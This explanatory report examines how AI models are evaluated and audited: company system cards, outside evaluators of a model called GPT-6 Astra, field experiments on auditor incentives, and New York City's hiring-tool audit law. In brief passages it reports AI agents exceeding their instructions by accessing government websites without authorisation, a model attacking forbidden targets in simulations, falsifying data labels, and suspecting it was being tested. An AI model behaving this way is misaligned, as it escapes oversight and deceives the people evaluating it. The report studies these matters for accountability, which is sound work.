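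A week before the cancellation, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while the industry faced new pressure to answer for abuse of its models. OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and the company still had a strong new model to sell. By mid-November it had released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

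Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but not how the company made it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

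Jain said that the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders cannot tell what the bar is. GPT-6 Astra met it despite the 60 attacks in the UK institute's simulation. Without comparable figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot judge whether it was much worse or only slightly worse.

### Racial bias in system cards

OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards from 2025 include results from BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. A question might describe a Black man and a white man outside a shop and ask which of them was planning to steal. In one version, the text gives no clue, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A second version adds evidence against one of the men, and the model should name him. Using both versions catches a model that gets the first right only by refusing to answer any question that mentions race.

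A good score on BBQ shows that a model avoids open stereotypes in short questions. It is weak evidence of how the model behaves in longer, more realistic tasks, such as the detailed hiring decisions in which Karvonen and Marks found bias that a simpler test had missed.

OpenAI has also run a test that is closer to ordinary use. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) compared answers to the same request from users with different names. When the answers differed, fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The test measured how ChatGPT treats its users, not how a model treats job applicants when an employer asks it to rank their CVs.

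Racial bias gets far less attention at release than cyber and biological risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the release-day summary for GPT-6 Astra, makes seven points. The first is about cyber abilities, and none is about bias. The system card lists ten evaluations of biological and chemical abilities, six automated evaluations of cyber abilities, and work by experts inside and outside the company. One test with images measures how safely the model handles requests for hateful material, but a model that refuses to write racist abuse can still rank Black applicants unfairly.

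The health section of the card gives overall scores on four sets of medical questions, but no separate scores by the patient's race. Many medical questions do not mention race, so testers would have to write versions of the same question that differ only in the patient's race and compare the answers.

One reason for the imbalance is that OpenAI's policy on severe risks covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches a set level in one of these areas needs stronger safeguards before release. The policy sets no such level for racial bias, so a bad result has no agreed consequence under it. Risks that could kill many people reasonably get more effort, but the cost of testing is a poor reason to leave out bias. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks for one of its tests, whereas a few hundred CVs per group could reveal a large gap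 in hiring decisions.

### Outside evaluation as companies now practise it

Several outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Conditions | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Whether the model attacks forbidden targets | Simulated systems only | Malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with more explicit instructions |
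| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, with fast access and visible reasoning for two of them | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SecureBio | Biological abilities | Several versions, including one that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests | The highest score it had seen on a virology test, 57.8% |
| Irregular | Hacking abilities | Closed systems without public internet | 86 of 226 challenges solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
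| Gray Swan | Resistance to hidden instructions in files and web pages | 1,810 attacks collected earlier in 2026 | At least one successful attack in 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% |

These tests provided information that OpenAI's own tests did not. The company's test with planted targets found no attacks, but the UK institute found dozens when it tested a different situation. None of the five evaluations was about racial bias.

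Apollo had three days to test Astra, which was enough for at least 30,000 runs of one test. Time matters more for interpreting the results than for running more tests. In 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's written reasoning included the suspicion that it was being tested. More runs of the same test would not make this less frequent. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

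Developers currently have most of the control over outside evaluation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies usually grant access to private information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Companies can strongly influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI summarizes the results of outside evaluations of GPT-6 Astra in its own system card.

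Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding process they call frontier AI auditing. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and examine the whole company as well as its models. They would see internal records, interview staff and choose their own criteria. They would also examine how the company uses its models before release, which would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

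The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for leading AI systems in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

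An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, and a major release to trigger a new review. With the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI expected users to find the change subtle and did not announce it in advance, so an auditor who had approved the earlier version might not have known there was anything new to check.

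The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction, but it does not list racial bias as a separate risk. An auditor could treat unequal performance as unintended behaviour, but someone would have to write that into the criteria.

Outside testers can get faults fixed before release. OpenAI has internal and external testers look for ways around a model's safeguards, fixes the weaknesses they find, and then checks that the same methods no longer work. But the company decides which findings to act on.

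Outside groups can examine a company's reasoning as well as its model, as METR did with Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' wishes was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

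METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Some of the omitted material may have been sensitive for good reasons, but Anthropic was deciding what to publish about its own monitoring.

Such evaluators may not be independent enough. They need companies' permission to see unreleased models, and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get it next time. When a company also pays for the evaluation, it can look for a lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and several of his colleagues on the paper work for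 groups that evaluate AI and could benefit if companies commissioned more audits.

METR's criticism of Anthropic and the UK institute's findings on Astra show that evaluators can deliver unwelcome results and that the public sometimes sees them. Nobody publishes the cases where an evaluator softens a finding or decides not to study something, so these examples don't show how often that happens.

### Competition and other incentives

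Companies seldom give competition as a reason for taking less care, but Anthropic came close in February 2026. In an update to its safety policy, it weakened an earlier commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic argued in the new policy, as quoted by Axios, that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

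This argument is stronger than a complaint about lost sales, because the public may be worse off if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, whether there is a disaster depends on how cautious the winner is. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. The argument also depends on how far a pause would set Anthropic back, which Anthropic has an interest in estimating high.

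OpenAI's experience in August gives a little evidence of how far a delay puts a company behind its competitors. It released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing the delay and claimed that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The delay had evidently not put OpenAI far behind. A year's pause might have, and Anthropic's old commitment did not limit a pause to a few weeks.

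The same companies have supported slowing down together. Anthropic called for a global pause in June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. This fits the view that they are more willing to stop if their rivals do too, although a company gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown until someone acts on it.

There is also some evidence that competition shortens testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate models, compared with several months previously. Apollo's three days with Astra are consistent with that report. But companies now run many tests automatically, so a shorter period does not necessarily mean fewer tests. OpenAI also spent several weeks strengthening and testing Astra's safeguards before it released the model. Short testing periods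 most hinder outsiders who need time to learn how a model behaves.

Plans to sell shares to the public could lead a company to release a product sooner or to be more cautious. Such a company has a reason to release products that will impress investors, but it must also tell them about serious risks and can be sued if it misleads them. Anthropic took a step towards a public sale with its amended securities filing of November 2026. No public record shows that a planned share sale changed the release date or testing of a particular model.

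Competition does not explain every poor decision. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it launched the model because users in the trial liked it, and mentions neither a rival nor a deadline. Commercial pressure may have made that evidence more persuasive, but relying on it is also an easy mistake when all the available figures look good.

### How far to trust company accounts

A company's account is most believable when it goes against the company's interest. OpenAI gained little by admitting that its testers had sensed something wrong with GPT-4o, and an outsider could not easily have found that out. The same applies to its publication of the UK institute's findings. There is less reason to trust its belief that its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI benefits if people accept it and the evidence comes from tests the company ran itself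 after the attack.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, though honest, does not name the people who approved it or say how many testers had doubts. Published results can also be wrong. Nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on medical questions because it had set up the tests incorrectly. It disclosed the correction in the system card, but customers who read the card at release had seen the wrong figures.

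The list of decisions is the least complete part of these records. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on the day the Wall Street Journal reported it, but companies may have dropped other models without telling anyone, or released some after equally worrying results that they never published.

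## Field experiments on auditors, inspectors and engineers

When a company picks its own evaluator and gets a good report, outsiders cannot tell what a different evaluator would have written. Researchers can answer questions like this with a field experiment, in which they change how part of a real market works and compare it with the rest. If they choose that part at random, a large difference afterwards is probably due to the change. The experiment most directly relevant to auditors was about factory pollution in India.

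### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly third-party audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

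The regulator agreed to try a different system. The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned 233 to the new system in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees |
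| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The repeat measurements usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit and gave the researchers readings close to the true pollution levels. Late in the second year, the colleges also took them at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. The auditors also reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% in the repeat measurements. A plant reported just below the limit counts as compliant, and may attract less attention than one that looks remarkably clean.

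Across all pollutants, about 56% of the repeat readings were within the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. Auditors had therefore falsely reported compliance in about 29% of cases. Under the reformed system, this gap was about 80% smaller, at about 5 percentage points. Some false reporting continued. 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

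Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how much readings vary, and using it lets researchers combine pollutants measured in different units.) A later summary by Duflo and colleagues puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41, and a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. The effect fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, though they think those readings were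 real because the plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator took severe action mainly against extreme violations. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in less than 10% of cases. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Accurate audits thus reduced pollution mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

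Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also measured results for only two years, and the people making the repeat measurements could eventually collude with the auditors. The state was persuaded, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the state's 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

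### Which of the four changes mattered

Every plant in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which of them worked. Testing all 16 combinations of the changes would have left about 30 plants for each, too few for a reliable comparison.

The changes were also meant to support one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when there are checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors without fixing the fee, an auditor could have demanded extra money for a good report.

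The timing of changes in reported pollution suggests that paying auditors for accuracy made their reports more accurate. In the reformed group, reported pollution had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when the payments began. The comparison group had no such jump. This evidence is weaker than the main result because every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for the payments at the same time. The researchers also showed auditors how their first-year readings had scored, which could have had its own effect.

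In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions each year for a fixed price of about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other sites. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the area and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Since 93% of cars passed, that is roughly 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

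Garages have a reason to be lenient when they inspect cars. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year, and a regular customer may spend thousands of dollars on servicing and repairs.

The researchers had not assigned rivals to garages at random, so they had to rule out other explanations, such as better-kept cars in crowded areas. They found no such increase in leniency at sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. At ordinary garages, the effect was limited to cars built before 2001, which are easier to pass by tampering with the car's computer. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded most strongly to competition. Better-kept cars probably would not produce all three patterns.

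In 2010 New York made nearly 7,000 checks on garages, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licences. Neither these checks nor the fixed price stopped drivers from favouring lenient testers, which suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the plants was an important part of the Gujarat reform. The comparison is loose, since garages also hoped to sell repairs, and New York's checks may have been easier to evade than Gujarat's repeat measurements.

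### Whether inspections reduce harm

A public inspector does not depend on the company for business, but the company may still ignore the inspection. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a companion experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator aimed at plants it suspected. Half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while the likely worst violators could get ten. The researchers estimate that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

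*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 workplaces that California officials picked at random for inspection, all in high-injury industries, with 409 similar workplaces that were not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no effect on sales, jobs or the firms' survival.

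Despite its title, the study was not quite a randomised experiment. In a review with the same title, the US Department of Labor explains that the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The department rates the evidence as moderate because the inspected and comparison workplaces had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections but could have differed in other ways.

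The same researchers later studied a national programme that used a real lottery to decide which of many highly dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports the results for 13,251 of them. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by only 3% over about four years, a result just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. This understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and did visit about a quarter of the others. Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) reports a 9% reduction over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, compared with Arnold Ventures' figure of 0.8. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so it spent between $1,400 and $4,300 for each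 serious injury avoided. These amounts exclude employers' own spending on safety.

Johnson and colleagues also estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. This estimate agrees with the companion experiment in Gujarat and suggests that auditors with limited time should start with the AI products most likely to do harm, such as those that affect arrests or medical care.

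### An experiment on AI engineers

Inspections can reveal a fault in a product, but engineers decide what goes into it. In interviews, people at technology companies blamed missed biases on poor data, launch dates and a lack of guidance. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested the effects of data and guidance on about 400 AI engineers. Most were students in a university machine-learning course, nearly a third of whom had worked as software engineers at well-known companies. The rest were more experienced freelancers.

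Each engineer built a model to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of information found in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. Together the models produced 8.2 million predictions. The researchers had everyone's real scores, so they could measure the errors exactly. They also gave each model pairs of candidates who differed only in sex.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first got unrepresentative training data. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), who registered the plan for the study, say the people in this data fitted the stereotype about who is good at maths, which biased the data against women. The second group got representative data. The third got the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth got both of these and a short, plain guide to correcting the bias. The researchers also varied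 the rewards within each group. For instance, some students needed a more accurate model to pass the assignment, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement.

Biased data were the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of good data came from the engineers' behaviour, since those with good data worked longer and responded more to the rewards. An extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

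The reminder made the models more accurate but did little to reduce bias. For example, if women's true average score is 100, four engineers' models might predict averages of 80, 85, 95 and 100 before a reminder, and 88, 89, 91 and 92 after it. The predictions are less scattered and the largest error falls from 20 points to 12, but they are still 10 points too low on average.

Engineers who understood the guide reduced the bias, but most did not follow it, and the group given it produced worse models than engineers who got only the reminder. A company that sends its staff a document about fairness might get a similar result, particularly if nobody checks whether they use it.

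The researchers also found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of unconscious bias wrote less biased models. But two men's models tended to make the same errors, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's. A mixed team may therefore be useful even if no member is less biased than the others.

The experiment is weaker evidence about companies than its size suggests. It tested for bias by sex, not race, and most participants did the task as homework. The researchers also put the bias in the data, so the result does not show that data are the main cause of bias in products on sale. More representative data would not have fixed the health software that predicted cost, for example, because its developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The engineers also had a stronger incentive to avoid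 bias than many do at work, because the researchers graded their models on a representative population, so underestimating women lowered their grades. A company that tests its product on data skewed in the same way as its training data would not see this error.

### Tools for foreseeing harm

Better data and reminders don't help much with harms that nobody has thought of. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that researchers have built to help people think of such harms. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a product's failures might affect different people. ExploreGen lists possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. BLIP summarises online articles about unwanted effects of digital products. Farsight shows developers reports of past incidents involving similar uses while they write instructions for an AI model.

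*AI LEGO* (2025) describes an experiment to test a tool of the same name for teams whose members have different jobs. A developer first drafted a plan for an AI product. A product manager and a designer then separately looked for choices in the plan that could cause harm later. Every participant used Google Docs, a version of the tool that took reviewers through the plan stage by stage, and a fuller version that also had them consider the plan from the viewpoint of particular people. Because the same people used all three, differences in skill between them should not distort the comparison.

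The experiment tests whether people can spot harms in a plan, which is a useful first step, but not whether a team facing a launch deadline would act on what it found. The plans also came from widely reported AI incidents, so some of the harms may have been familiar, and harms that nobody has yet reported are harder to foresee.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for tests of such tools, and that earlier studies did not account for this. If most engineers in a company would ignore a tool, as most of those in the maths experiment ignored the guide, an experiment on enthusiasts will overestimate its benefits. A fairer test would give the tool to randomly chosen product teams, including reluctant ones, and count the faults that outsiders later found in their products.

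### How far the results carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every third-party audit market, and in every such market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. Some evidence comes from finance, where a study by Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market, apparently because agencies were competing for the companies that paid them. AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators, so those evaluators probably face similar pressure. But the 80% reduction in false reports in Gujarat may not carry over to AI, because the old system there was so bad that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed its reports were unreliable. Where auditors are more careful to begin with, a reform has less false reporting to remove.

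Pollution is also easier to audit than racial bias, because everyone involved in Gujarat knew what a particulate reading meant and what the limit was. Bias can be measured in several ways, and the results can conflict. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. In both groups, the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

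| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| All applicants recommended | 50% | 32% |
| Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

An auditor who compares error rates will find no difference between the groups, but one who compares recommendation rates will find a gap of 18 percentage points. An employer will also find that a recommendation is much less reliable for the second group. All three calculations are correct, so a company could get a favourable report from an honest auditor by asking for the measure that suits it. Repeating the audit would not expose this, because a second auditor using the same measure would get the same numbers. Someone other than the company would need to choose the measure and set a limit before the audit.

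Test results can be manipulated even when there is an agreed limit. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its car emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

Audits of AI products could be easier to repeat than audits of factories in one respect. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a second auditor who gives the same photos or CVs to the same version of a product should get nearly the same results. If the company updates its model in the ten days between an audit and a repeat test, however, different results could mean either that the first auditor was wrong or that the product changed. The second auditor could tell which by testing a saved copy of the audited version.

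The plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance, so a plant could have run its cleaning equipment just for that day. The repeat visits were unannounced. An AI auditor could also test a product without warning by using an ordinary customer's account, though a model may still detect a test from its content.

Accurate reports may also have less effect on AI companies than on Gujarat's dirtiest plants, which risked closure. UK police got an accurate report on their face recognition software and kept the more biased setting. An accurate report gives a company little reason to change a product unless a regulator, court or customer will act on it.

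Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them wanted the work than the experiment needed. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and each needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might last longer than a year where auditors need a long time to get to know a client, as in financial auditing.

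There are too few leading AI developers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but many employers use hiring software. A regulator could assign and pay the auditors for a random half of a few hundred employers, while the rest kept choosing their own. A second auditor could then retest the tools in both groups with some of the same CVs, which would show how often the first auditors had reported a biased tool as fair.

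## Laws that require audits and impact assessments, and how they have worked

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. Because employers must publish the results, researchers can see how companies respond when they are required to test. Canada, the European Union and California require other kinds of checks, and Congress is considering several more.

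### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool, and must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

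These duties fall on the employer, although a vendor usually builds the tool and holds much of the data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (2024). One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to complying with the law, and others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had kept data from them.

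The audit must normally use records of how the tool treated real applicants. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' records. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no standards. A new product has no records yet, so its audit has the loosest rules. The law works better as a check on products already in use than as a test before release.

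The employer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. An auditor may not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either, but the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, according to people Groves and colleagues interviewed.

### What the impact ratio measures

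The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 60 of 1,000 Black applicants, the rates are 10% and 6%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is

6% / 10% = 0.6

Under the four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb and not a legal limit, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no limit, and according to the city's guidance it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

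The ratio does not account for who was qualified. The hypothetical hiring tool that recommended 50% of one group and 32% of the other had a ratio of 0.64, even though it made errors at the same rate in both groups. A useless tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. An auditor could learn more by sending the tool CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, but the law does not require this.

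Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, and 500 from each group score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews the top 200, who include 140 white and 60 Black applicants, the ratio of the Black interview rate to the white interview rate is 0.43.

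Combining employers' records can also hide a difference in how often racial groups are selected. Suppose one employer's tool selects 250 of 500 white applicants and 150 of 500 Black applicants, and another employer using the same tool gets the reverse. Each employer has a ratio of 0.6 for the group it selects less often. Together they selected 400 of 1,000 applicants from each group, so the combined ratio is 1. The city's guidance allows an auditor to combine these records even if the employers were hiring for different kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the guidance does not address the difference between one ratio for all positions and a separate ratio for each position.

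*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, found a similar problem in real data. Women were 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the researchers found five disparities when they looked at separate hiring stages and kinds of job. For example, women were shortlisted for full-time jobs at 0.76 times the rate of men.

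The law requires results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but not by age or disability. This is still more than many companies' own tests provide. An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Small groups produce unreliable ratios, but if auditors leave them out every year, nobody finds out how a tool treats them. Combining several years of records would make the ratios more reliable.

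### How employers decide that the law does not apply

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

For example, if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its screening, work experience 35% and education 25%, the law applies because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the employer keeps the same tool and gives its score the same weight, but raises work experience to 40% and lowers education to 20%, the law no longer applies, unless the score can overrule the other factors.

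Groves and colleagues found that software vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools the law covers. Civil society groups asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to avoid the law, but industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them. The civil society groups' concern was reasonable, since the employer decides whether its tool is covered and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

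### How many employers published audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to count the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

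The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The students might have found no audit because an employer used no such tool, had decided that the law did not cover its tool, or had posted the audit where they could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is less informative about shops, warehouses and restaurants.

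Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but audit firms said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several firms had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer removed an audit with two low ratios from its website, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

An employer can have a financial reason to hide a bad result. If it used an unaudited tool every day for a year, the maximum fine would be about $547,500, assuming the city counts one violation a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing. Economists predict this incentive to avoid testing, or to hide the results, when a test result can become evidence in court. A law could reduce this incentive by making the fine larger than the likely cost of disclosure, or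 by giving employers some legal protection if they publish a bad result and fix the fault.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, while an industry report estimates that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all such software, so the gap overstates how many companies failed to comply.

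At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because the reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, and an audit can easily include one low ratio even if most are high. Some low ratios may be due to chance, particularly in small groups. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants did worse than a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

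A more serious weakness is that in 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selected 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 90 of 1,000 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and also assessed 200 people of unknown race. If all 200 were Black and none was selected, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 90 out of 1,200, or 7.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75.

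Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each published ratio where they could. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The people with missing information are unlikely to all belong to the same group, so the researchers also did the calculation assuming that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants. Under that assumption, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. These figures show how uncertain the audits are, and do not mean that 28% or 70% of the results were unfair.

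Some audits were of little use for other reasons. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats real people. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Several companies that used the same vendor's tools published what seem to be the same results, so readers could not tell how any one company's applicants had fared.

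Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. But they published their data and code, so others can check the counts.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

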